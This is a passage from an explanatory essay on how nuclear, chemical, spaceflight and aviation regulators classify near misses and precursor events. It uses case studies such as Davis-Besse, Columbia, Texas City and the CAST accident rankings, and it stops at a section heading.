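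After an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage. They use an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safety system according to whether it works. They multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in core damage, then add the results. Anything that failed in the event gets a failure probability of 1, while equipment that worked usually keeps some chance of failing, because it might not work next time.

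A hypothetical plant has two emergency diesel generators. Each fails 4% of the time, and both fail 0.2% of the time, slightly more than 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% because a single fault can disable both. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core for a while, but it fails 5% of the time. If the pump fails too, there is a 10% chance that power will not return soon enough. If a generator works, the core is in danger only if the feedwater pumps (0.01%) and an emergency method of cooling (2%) both fail.

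| Path to core damage after a loss of outside power | Both generators available | One generator already broken |
|---|---|---|
| No generator works, steam-driven pump fails, power returns too late | 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A generator works, but feedwater and emergency cooling fail | 0.998 × 0.0001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.96 × 0.0001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 × 10⁻⁴ |
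| Total | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The same power cut is about 17 times as dangerous with one generator broken, even if the other starts and nobody outside the plant notices.

The second calculation is for equipment that was broken when nothing else went wrong. Here the analysts want the added risk:

added risk = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal core damage frequency) × time the fault lasted

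Suppose the invented plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. With both generators available, these losses lead to core damage 0.03 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.36 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. With one broken, they do so 0.03 × 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ = 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. The increase is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, so a generator that is broken for three months adds 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.25 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. If it is broken for two months, it adds just under 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

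That difference matters because 10⁻⁶ is the program's basic threshold for a precursor. The NRC uses similar bands to colour-code the faults its inspectors find, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

| Probability of core damage | Precursor program | Inspection colour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
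| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ or more | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress | Red |

An event that could start an accident sometimes needs a probability of core damage higher than the usual 10⁻⁶ to count as a precursor. The NRC calculates the probability of core damage if the same plant lost both its feedwater and the condenser that normally removes heat, and uses the result as the threshold if it is above 10⁻⁶. This rule is meant to exclude routine shutdowns, but it can also exclude an event more dangerous than one that counts. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford shut down the reactor and cut outside power to half of its safety equipment. The event scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it was not a precursor. That July, a loss of outside power at South Texas 1 was a precursor with a score of only 4 × 10⁻⁶.

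South Texas 1 also had a faulty relief valve for exactly one year, with a preliminary score of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The fault must therefore have raised the core damage frequency by 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. If the plant had found it after three months, the added risk would have been 0.75 × 10⁻⁶, and the same defect would not have counted.

The program also scored events from before 1979, but its scores would not have made the September 1977 event at Davis-Besse stand out. That event scores 10⁻³, just enough for the top class. Of the 14 other events from 1977 and 1978 in that class, 11 score higher, including an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California that scores 0.3. Davis-Besse may score lower partly because, in the NRC's diagram of the event, core damage required operators to leave the second valve open as well. That would normally be unlikely, but it became much more likely once their training had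 taught them to misread the leak.

### From events to rules

Twice in February 1983, three days apart, the automatic shutdown system failed at Salem 1 in New Jersey. Either of two breakers should have been enough to shut down the reactor, but the same kind of latch had jammed in both, and operators had to shut it down by hand. The NRC later estimated the event's probability of core damage at 5 × 10⁻³. An analyst who treated the breakers as independent and multiplied their failure rates would have thought a double failure extremely unlikely.

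In 1984 the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.62, which covers reactors that fail to shut down when they should. At plants of Salem's type, it requires separate equipment to start the backup feedwater pumps and stop the turbine when a shutdown fails. The agency had already proposed rules on the problem in 1981, so the failures at Salem probably sped up the rule but did not prompt it. There is little reason to think the event's estimated probability of core damage influenced the rule, because two failed shutdowns in a week would have alarmed regulators without it.

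Precursor data could have mattered more for station blackout, the loss of both outside power and the plant's emergency generators. Between 1974 and 1981, at least eight significant precursors combined a full or partial loss of outside power with problems in the generators or their supporting equipment. One was an ice storm at Haddam Neck in Connecticut, where workers had to start a generator's cooling pump by hand. Another was a power cut at Davis-Besse that lasted less than half a minute. Each looks minor alone, and analysts need a model to see that they were steps towards the same accident.

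The station blackout rule, 10 CFR 50.63, followed in 1988. It requires each plant to be able to cool its core for a set time without alternating current. That time depends on how many emergency power sources the plant has, how reliable they are, how often outside power is likely to fail, and how long it would take to restore. The event tree above uses much the same quantities, so this style of analysis clearly shaped the rule. It is less certain that the precursor scores themselves influenced it, since the NRC also had separate studies of power cuts and generators.

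The record is clearer for the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States, after which the NRC scored eight losses of outside power within four months of receiving the reports. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) reports that the NRC used the results in its action plan on the reliability of the electrical grid.

### Davis-Besse again

In February 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the acid had left 6.35 mm of stainless steel where the lid normally also had 165 mm of carbon steel. If this layer had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water.

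The plant had two other faults that would have made such a leak harder to survive. Debris could have blocked the drain that collects leaked water for reuse and damaged the emergency pumps. NRC inspectors rated the three faults separately, as red for the lid, yellow for the drain and white for the pumps. The precursor program measures how dangerous a plant was as it actually stood, so its analysts assessed the faults together. *Transmittal of Preliminary Davis-Besse ASP Analysis for Internal and Licensee Peer Review* (Baranowsky, 2004) gives a score of 6 × 10⁻³, much higher than any of the separate ratings implied. Only four of the 18 significant precursors since 1979 had scored higher.

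Different assumptions about the drain alone moved the score between 2 × 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻², though that whole range is in the top class. The score took two and a half years to produce, partly because researchers had to analyse metal from the damaged lid and estimate how likely the lid was to burst. Long before then, the NRC had required the plant to stay shut until all significant deficiencies were corrected, so the agency did not need the score to recognize the danger.

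### A scale for the public

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is much quicker to apply. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed it in 1989. According to *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a page from Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, the scale is meant to tell the public promptly and consistently how significant an event is. Countries can issue a provisional rating and correct it later.

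Level 0 is for events without safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are "incidents", and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate events on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation inside a plant, and "defence in depth". *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), explains that defence in depth covers events that had no direct effect on people or the environment but in which safety measures did not work as intended.

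INES therefore rates near misses no higher than level 3, the limit for failures of defence in depth. In 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. The precursor program puts the chance of core damage in this event at 40%. On INES, a similar fire that released no radiation and did not damage the core could be rated no higher than level 3, while Three Mile Island is at level 5. That is reasonable for telling people whether they are in danger. The precursor score is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix, although it covers only damage to reactor cores. IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2008) also applies INES to events in the transport, storage and use of radioactive material.

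### What the models leave out

A score includes only the dangers that someone has put into the plant's model. Before workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse, the NRC suspected that parts of the lid had cracked. NIRS (2002), a report by anti-nuclear campaigners, quotes the NRC staff's estimate that the cracking added between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year to the core damage frequency. The later score for the year before the discovery was about 46 times the top of that range. Some of the difference came from the drain and the pumps, but the lid contributed more than either.

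The estimate did not allow for a hole of that kind, so better arithmetic would not have closed the gap. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes only two earlier cases of such corrosion, both in 1987, and says the discovery surprised the NRC and the industry. A task force nevertheless concluded that the near miss was preventable, partly because the NRC, the owner and the industry had failed to follow up earlier experience.

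The models have also left out whole categories of hazard. The NRC did not finish adding earthquakes until December 2017, and high winds followed in 2020. In 2024 most models still left out fires and floods inside the plant, even though the Browns Ferry fire has one of the highest scores in the program's history. Analysts do score a fire that shuts down a reactor. But if a pump is broken and no fire occurs, they may have to judge from other studies how much worse the broken pump would have made a fire.

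The NRC answers partly that its models are close to the more detailed ones that plant owners use. Reyes reports that they capture 80–85% of the core damage frequency in the owners' models. This is reassuring about simplification, but both sets of models could still omit the same danger. The agency's procedures are a better answer. Reviewers can select any event that their experience suggests could have led to core damage, even if it meets none of the other criteria, and analysts can change the model to fit what happened. In 2004 the NRC was developing new methods for about two unusual events a year. This allows the program to learn from surprises, but only after someone has found them.

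In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports, analysed 24 and found nine precursors, plus the Waterford generator case, which had no report. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. But the count is a poor measure of the risk, because two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. Emergency generator failures are becoming more prominent. They accounted for 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the record set in 1990–1992. The program has identified no significant precursor since Davis-Besse in 2002.

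## 1992–2010: Hazards left outside the rules by their category

The NRC's models left out the kind of cavity found at Davis-Besse because nobody had thought to include it. Other industries have overlooked known hazards because of how they classified them.

### Reactive chemicals

In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. A plant under the standard must analyse what could go wrong in its process and run a 14-part safety programme. The standard covers flammable liquids and gases as a class, once a plant has 10,000 pounds of them in one place, but it covers toxic and reactive chemicals only if they are on a list. OSHA chose the reactive ones from a 1975 guide by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which rated chemicals from 0 to 4 for instability. A chemical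 rated 4 can readily explode at normal temperature and pressure. One rated 3 can explode only if something strong sets it off or it gets hot in a confined space. Of the 137 entries on OSHA's list, 38 were rated 3 or 4.

NFPA designed the ratings for firefighters and other emergency crews. The ratings describe how unstable a substance is by itself, but are a poor guide to how it will behave in a hot reactor or in contact with anything except water. A chemical with a low rating can therefore be very dangerous in the wrong mixture.

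The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) describes one such case. In April 1995 workers at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, were blending aluminium powder, rated 1, with sodium hydrosulfite, rated 2. Neither chemical was on OSHA's list. Water got into the blender, probably through a mechanical failure, and the mixture began to react. It ignited while workers were trying to empty the blender, and five employees died.

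The board, a federal agency, investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone. For its study, it searched more than 40 sources for accidents at American industrial sites between January 1980 and June 2001 caused mainly by uncontrolled reactions. Its definition of a reactive incident included events that could have done serious harm, but it counted only those that caused death, injury, major damage or contamination, or that made people outside the site evacuate or shelter. It found 167 incidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA's standard nor a similar rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered.

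The ratings of the chemicals involved show that a longer list would have helped little. The last column gives the running total of the shares, from the top row down.

| NFPA rating | Share of the 167 incidents | Share within reach of a list that goes down to this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 31% |
| 1 | 11% | 42% |
| 0 | 21% | 63% |
| Not rated | 36% | – |

After the Napp explosion, six labour unions asked OSHA to add the chemicals rated 1 and 2. Adding them would still have missed more than half of the incidents. The board concluded that no list of single chemicals would be adequate, and that regulators had to consider combinations of chemicals and the conditions in which plants use them.

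The study cannot show how well the 1992 standard worked, because it includes incidents from before that year and the board warned that its sources were too patchy to estimate rates. But it does help explain why officials had not seen the pattern. OSHA's inspection database contained 70% of the incidents but did not identify any of them as reactive. On EPA's accident form, companies chose from gas release, liquid spill, fire or explosion, which all describe the outcome rather than the cause. Yet more than 90% of the incidents involved hazards that chemists had already described in published literature.

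The board asked OSHA to extend its standard to reactive mixtures and to start recording reactive incidents. OSHA had already passed up several chances to act. In 1997, its joint investigation with EPA of the Napp explosion had recommended that both agencies consider listing more reactive chemicals. Trade groups for the chemical and oil industries had opposed any change, arguing that it would be expensive, especially for small firms, and achieve little. OSHA put the question on its agenda in May 2001 but dropped it later that year. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act Program* (2003) attributes the decision to drop it to a lack of resources.

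OSHA again declined to widen the standard after the study. According to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards*, the agency planned to offer guidance and to rely on its general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognized hazards. An agreed industry standard is one way to prove that an industry recognizes a hazard, but OSHA had told the board that it knew of none for managing reactive hazards. EHS Today's *Safety Board Calls OSHA's Inaction on Reactives "Unacceptable"* (2004) reports that the board voted unanimously to reject OSHA's response.

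New Jersey had the same evidence and heard similar objections, but it wrote a rule. Its 2003 regulations name some unstable substances individually. For mixtures, they list chemical groups known to take part in violent reactions. A plant that deliberately mixes such chemicals is covered if the reaction releases at least 100 calories per gram and the vessel holds more than a set quantity, which is lower for reactions that release more heat. A hundred calories would warm a gram of water by 100 °C, and a gram of many organic liquids by about twice that.

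Companies complained that they might have to test 20 or more process streams at $3,000 each to find out whether the rule applied. In response, the state accepted a simpler screening test that cost $500 to $1,000. It expected the change to bring about 40 facilities under the rule, which the unions thought was far too few. The heat test also does not cover accidental mixing. At a Michigan leather works in 1999, a supervisor mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for another chemical and sent it to the wrong tank, and the resulting gas killed the truck driver.

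New Jersey's choice suggests that OSHA's category explains how the gap arose, but not why it lasted. By 1997 OSHA knew that its list might be too short, and by 2003 it could see a working alternative. From then on, cost, resources and a preference for voluntary measures probably mattered more than the category. Officials can understand a hazard and still decline to act, as aviation officials did when they refused to put a warning label on a Washington helicopter chart before the 2025 collision there.

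A wider rule would not have prevented every death. Hydroxylamine was already on OSHA's list when it exploded at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania in 1999 and killed five people. But the gap in federal coverage of reactive hazards remains, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2023) criticized it again after an explosion killed a worker at the Optima Belle plant in West Virginia in December 2020.

### The foam that hit Columbia

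If NASA managers called an event an "in-flight anomaly", a particular part of the agency was required to fix the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the crew or the vehicle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined how managers applied this label to the foam that fell off the space shuttle's fuel tank.

The foam insulated the tank, and the shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the flight. The tank shed foam on most flights anyway. Managers could close an anomaly by calling it an "accepted risk", meaning a threat that NASA understood, could not eliminate and considered unlikely to recur, or "not a safety-of-flight issue", meaning that it posed no threat. Over the years they came to use the two labels almost interchangeably, and to treat foam damage as a repair job between flights.

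Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the shuttle joined the tank.

| Flight | Foam lost from the ramp area | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Anomaly, closed after repairs to the shuttle's tiles |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a hole up to 28 inches wide | Anomaly, closed after workers made vent holes in the foam |
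| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two anomalies, one closed as an accepted risk and the other as not a safety issue |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action", with no anomaly |

The piece of foam from STS-112 gouged the insulation on one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended calling the loss an anomaly, as managers had done with every earlier bipod loss they knew about. Managers instead assigned the tank project an "action", which required it to find the cause and propose a fix. The action was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight. NASA's rules did not require an action to be raised at the next readiness review,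 and the documents from Columbia's review contain no discussion of the STS-112 foam.

NASA did discuss the foam before the flight in between. Its safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam. The calculation used only the 61 flights since the last bipod loss that NASA knew of, and it gave equal weight to the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever seen a loss. The accident board looked at the 72 flights with good enough pictures of the left ramp and found seven losses, including Columbia's, or about one flight in ten.

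Foam struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Managers treated the strike as a maintenance matter and declined to request pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The board counted the decision to keep flying after STS-112 among those most directly linked to the accident. It thought a more serious classification might have changed how managers reacted to the strike on Columbia, or stopped the launch. It recommended that an independent technical authority decide what counts as an anomaly, which would take the decision away from managers who also had a schedule to meet. NASA also removed the foam ramp from the tank. The next shuttle to fly, in July 2005, lost a large piece of foam from another part of the tank. The piece missed the shuttle, but NASA still grounded the fleet for almost a year.

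Classifying foam loss as an anomaly might not have saved Columbia by itself. NASA had closed earlier anomalies on weak grounds, in one case two days before the next launch. It also flew nine missions with a foam anomaly from a 1997 flight still open while it tried out fixes.

Schedule pressure also seems to have influenced the choice of label. NASA was trying to complete a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten launches in under 16 months. A long delay to the flight after STS-112 would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit.

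The foam's classification probably made some difference. If it had been an open anomaly, it would have been on the agenda for Columbia's review, and managers who had just discussed it might have been more willing to ask for pictures. The deeper problem was that managers took each safe landing as evidence that foam was harmless, a mistake people also make in experiments on near misses.

### Texas City

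BP judged safety at its five American refineries largely by injury rates. Those rates miss most overfilled towers and unignited gas leaks, because they usually injure nobody.

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people, who were in or near temporary trailers, and injured more than 170. The same stack had released flammable vapour or caught fire eight times between 1994 and 2004.

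BP set up an outside panel under the former secretary of state James Baker. The panel found that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries but had not emphasized process safety, the prevention of major leaks, fires and explosions. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* quotes the panel's central finding that BP mistook improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel's consultants found that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*.

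The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that a long period without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well, and can make people complacent. Treating such a period as proof of safety was much the same mistake NASA made with the foam. A manager who relied on Heinrich's triangle would have found BP's injury figures reassuring.

### Four tiers of process safety events

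In its own report on the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting and use new indicators of safety. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published indicators for the whole industry in its Recommended Practice 754, which sorts events and other warning signs into four tiers. The quantities in the table apply to flammable gas that escapes outdoors.

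| Tier | What it counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A release that kills someone or keeps an injured worker off the job, or one of at least 500 kg in an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A release that causes a milder recordable injury, or one of at least 50 kg in an hour |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tower that goes above its safe limit, an emergency shutdown, or a smaller leak |
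| 4 | Weaknesses in how the plant manages safety | Overdue inspections or unfinished training |

Suppose an outdoor pipe leaks 300 kg of propane in less than an hour, but the gas does not ignite and nobody is hurt. The leak is in Tier 2 because it is between 50 and 500 kg. If it injured a worker who had to miss work the next day, it would move up to Tier 1. If the same 300 kg escaped evenly over ten hours, only 30 kg would escape in any one hour, and the leak would drop to Tier 3.

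These thresholds cover much smaller events than an earlier scheme did. From 1996, the main American chemical trade association collected reports of process accidents from its members. It generally counted harmless releases of flammable material only above 5,000 pounds (about 2,270 kg), so the 300 kg propane leak would not have qualified.

Tier 3 covers near misses, such as a tower that operators overfilled during a start-up but drained in time. API intends companies to publish their figures for Tiers 1 and 2, and to use Tiers 3 and 4 mainly within each plant. This makes some sense, because plants set their own safe limits, and one with strict limits will record more Tier 3 events than a careless one. But it means outsiders still see very few near misses.

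The top two tiers also reflect what happened more than what could have happened. A 300 kg leak that hurts nobody is in Tier 2 whether it occurs beside a crowded trailer or in an empty corner of the site, although a leak near the trailer could have killed many more people.

OSHA's standard covers large quantities of flammable liquid, so it applied to the unit at Texas City, unlike the blender at Napp. The gap was in what BP's senior managers measured. Tiers like API's would have made the danger harder for them to overlook but might not have prevented the explosion. ISHN also describes dangerously thin pipes that BP ignored and overdue equipment tests, problems that staff could recognize without a new category. The refinery's owners had also passed up chances to replace the vent stack with a flare, which would have burned off escaping gas. API's tiers are a voluntary measure of safety and do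 not oblige a company to replace anything.

### What counts as a near miss in law?

American law has required some chemical plants to investigate near misses since 1992, although it did not use the term. OSHA's standard applies to any incident that "resulted in, or could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release. EPA adopted almost the same wording in its chemical accident rule, the Risk Management Program, in 1996. Companies must write a report on each investigation but, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out, do not have to send it to OSHA, so the agency may not learn of the near misses they investigate.

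The wording "could reasonably have resulted in" also leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises too high and a relief valve opens. One engineer could reasonably call this a near miss, because the reactor might have burst if the valve had stuck. Another could reasonably say that a catastrophe was never likely, because the safety equipment worked.

EPA tried to make the duty clearer in January 2017 by adding the words "near miss" to its rule. It also required companies to look for the root causes of both near misses and accidents. It gave examples of near misses, including relief valve activations and emergency shutdowns, but no formal definition. Companies objected that the term was too vague and might force them to carry out expensive investigations of ordinary disturbances that their safety systems had handled. In December 2019, under a new administration, EPA removed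 both the term and the root-cause requirement, which had not yet come into force, citing the cost and the advantage of staying consistent with OSHA.

EPA returned to the question in 2022, after another change of administration, and asked for comments on a possible definition of "near miss." Its final rule of March 2024 left the term undefined and restored root-cause investigations only for accidents that do enough harm to meet the agency's reporting threshold.

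Party politics explains much, but not all, of this history. EPA changed direction each time the White House changed hands, but the administration that brought back the root-cause requirement in 2024 still left near misses out of it. Near misses are also hard to define. A definition that covers every relief valve opening would require a very large number of investigations, while one based on how bad the outcome could have been would leave companies and inspectors arguing over each case. API avoids the problem in Tier 3 by letting plants set their own limits, but a regulator would find such limits hard to enforce.

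In March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule as well, more than two years before the new investigation requirements were due to apply. At the start of 2026, therefore, the test from the 1990s was still in force and chemical companies had no official definition of a near miss.

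## 1997–2023: Aviation's accident categories and the rules they produced

Unlike the American chemical industry, aviation has an official worldwide definition of a near miss. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, classifies events by severity. An accident kills or seriously injures someone, does serious damage to the aircraft, or leaves it missing. A serious incident is one in which "an accident nearly occurred". An incident is anything else that affects or could affect safety. According to *Occurrence Class Taxonomy* (2025), an entry in the online reference SKYbrary, the European air traffic body Eurocontrol also has a class for incidents with no safety significance, which would not be incidents under ICAO's definition.

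An event's class largely determines whether a country has to investigate it, but doesn't describe what happened. A jet that misses a hill by 50 feet and a jet that stalls and recovers just above the ground may both be serious incidents, yet they need different remedies. Analysts therefore also sort events by kind, giving each one or more occurrence categories, and they use the same categories for crashes and near misses.

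### How the categories work

The categories come from a team that ICAO set up in 1999 with the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), an American group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. SKYbrary's *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)* explains that the lack of standard terms had made it hard to share and analyse safety data. The team has a chair from each organization, and its members include pilots' associations, regulators and accident investigators from several countries.

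CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) defines 36 categories, including "other" and "unknown". Controlled flight into terrain covers collisions and near collisions with the ground, water or an obstacle when there is no sign that the crew had lost control. Loss of control in flight includes stalls and other extreme departures from the intended path. A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway or its protected area.

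An event with several features can have several codes, but some rules limit the choice.

| Event | Categories |
|---|---|
| Ice builds up on the wings and the aircraft stalls | Icing and loss of control |
| A minor fault distracts the crew, who then lose control | Component failure and loss of control |
| A part breaks and makes the aircraft uncontrollable | Component failure only |
| A crew lands on the wrong runway | Navigation error and runway incursion |
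| A crew flies into a mountain at night, fully in control | Controlled flight into terrain |
| A pilot crashes on purpose | Security |

The team revises the list every few years and logs the changes. In October 2008 it gave bird strikes, which it had counted as "other", their own category, and suggested that users recode their old records so that bird strikes would not seem to begin that year. It added navigation errors and medical events in 2013, and in 2017 it extended the fuel category to drones whose batteries run out.

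The log does not give a general test for adding a category, but *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*, from Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, does. Events must either be reported often or be rare but important. The international team cannot make anyone adopt its categories, so it offers them as a target for organizations planning new systems.

### Choosing what to fix

CAST began in 1997, after American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months, killing 841 people. A White House commission had called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. An FAA analyst who took part describes in AeroSafety World (2007) how CAST decided where to start. It collected the accidents from 1987–1996 that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, gave each a single type, and chose the three types that caused the most deaths: controlled flight into terrain, loss of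 control, and accidents during approach and landing.

These types overlapped, because a crew can fly into a hill while approaching an airport. CAST eventually had one team plan remedies for both, and its analysts later stopped separating accident types by phase of flight.

The terrain group studied ten well-documented crashes. For each, it set out the sequence of events, identified what people or equipment had done wrong or failed to do, and listed measures that might have helped. It scored 106 possible measures for effectiveness. Another group then assessed whether each was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, achievable on time and acceptable to the public. It also asked whether each could avoid a lengthy regulatory process, so CAST's method favoured voluntary action over new rules.

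To compare projects, CAST weighted past accidents by severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident. Its charts show fatality risk in "full planeloads", where an accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1.

Suppose three accidents have severities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.6. A warning device with a 90% chance of preventing the worst one would remove 0.9 / 1.6 = 56% of the risk. A landing course with a 50% chance of preventing each of the other two would remove 0.3 / 1.6 = 19%. If CAST only counted accidents, the course would look slightly better, because it would prevent one accident on average and the device only 0.9.

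Weighting by deaths put turbulence low on the list. It had killed four people in 50 years but caused the largest share of serious injuries, many of them to flight attendants. CAST started studying it in 1999, but the resulting projects did not begin until 2003.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), a more recent ranking, covers 65 accidents with a combined fatality risk equal to 13.9 full planeloads. Failures of parts other than engines rank first, ahead of loss of control and controlled flight into terrain. The coding rules may partly explain this order, because a crash in which a broken part makes the aircraft uncontrollable counts only as a component failure. Loss of control might rank first if analysts could use both codes.

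The chart's 14 categories do not include midair collisions or runway incursions. A ranking of past accidents gives no weight to a hazard that has produced only close calls, as helicopter traffic near Washington had before January 2025. CAST knew about this weakness. Its runway incursion group had already begun to work from incidents, and its analysts' job was to find risks in incident data before they led to accidents.

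### Terrain warnings

In December 1995 American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The aircraft carried the kind of ground warning device that the FAA had required since 1974, but the warning came too late. Such devices typically gave 20 seconds of warning or less. A newer type detected terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, and one approved version gave a first alert about 60 seconds before impact.

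The NTSB asked the FAA to examine the new device and require it if it worked. The FAA commissioned two studies of controlled flight into terrain between 1985 and 1995. Both found that the device could have prevented 95–100% of the accidents they analysed. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) made it compulsory on American turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats, and on all turbine-powered airliners. Older aircraft had until March 2005 to comply.

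Most of the argument was about which aircraft to include. In 1978 the FAA had left many turboprops out of its earlier rule because most experts thought they could climb away from danger more easily than jets. Later studies contradicted this, and the FAA extended that rule to larger turboprops in 1992. When manufacturers and private operators asked for exemptions from the 2000 rule, the FAA replied that 33 of the 44 accidents in one of its studies involved turboprops. It exempted flights for parachuting, firefighting and crop spraying, and it allowed a cheaper version of the device on smaller aircraft after conceding that it had underestimated the cost.

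The device seems to have worked very well. In May 2006, Potter reported to CAST in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* that no American aircraft carrying it had ever had such an accident. But the device cannot force a crew to respond. Flight Safety Foundation describes 38 accidents of this type in which only three aircraft had a working device. In each of those three, the crew had at least 30 seconds' warning.

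The FAA proposed the rule in August 1998, three months before CAST received its terrain group's report. CAST made these accidents its top priority but did not originate the rule, and the category itself probably had more influence on it. Researchers had been studying controlled flight into terrain as a distinct problem since the early 1970s. The crews made many different mistakes, such as misreading a chart or misunderstanding a clearance, but they all flew a working aircraft towards the ground without realizing it, so one device could interrupt all of these accidents at the same point.

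### Upset training

Loss of control became the leading cause of death in commercial aviation, according to Potter, and no single device could deal with it. CAST's loss-of-control group identified 292 possible measures, nearly three times as many as the terrain group. CAST accepted the group's report in December 2000, and a second group then narrowed the measures to changes in aircraft design, procedures and training. The training included "advanced maneuvers", meaning practice in recovering from an upset, in which an aircraft pitches, rolls or slows far outside its normal limits.

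The FAA did not require such training for airline pilots until 2013. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its way into Buffalo, New York, after the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls, which made the stall worse. Fifty people died. Congress ordered the FAA in 2010 to require training in stalls and upsets, and the resulting rule, 14 CFR 121.423, makes pilots practise recovering from both in a simulator. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply.

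By then CAST had known for nearly two decades that loss of control was one of the leading causes of death, and had identified training as part of the solution. The ranking probably helped by giving officials a remedy that experts had already examined, but the training became compulsory only after a crash and an act of Congress.

### Did fatality risk fall by 83%?

The FAA often cites an 83% fall in the fatality risk of American commercial flying between 1998 and 2008. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* presents this as a result of CAST's work. NHTSA (2016), a publication from the US road safety regulator, credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The second account is easier to defend because airlines were replacing old aircraft anyway and the terrain warning rule was already in preparation.

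CAST also started after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely whatever it did. CAST itself estimated a 73% reduction in risk for 2007. It got that figure by adding up the expected effects of its projects, which depended on analysts' judgement of how well each project would have worked.

Even so, CAST probably deserves much of the credit. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 review by Congress's auditors, found that the problems CAST and its government partners had chosen accounted for more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents in 1988–1997. CAST estimated that its plan would cost $540 million and cut the average cost of accidents from $90 to $32 per flight. It rejected proposals that would have cost far more for little extra safety.

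### What happened when runway incursions changed meaning

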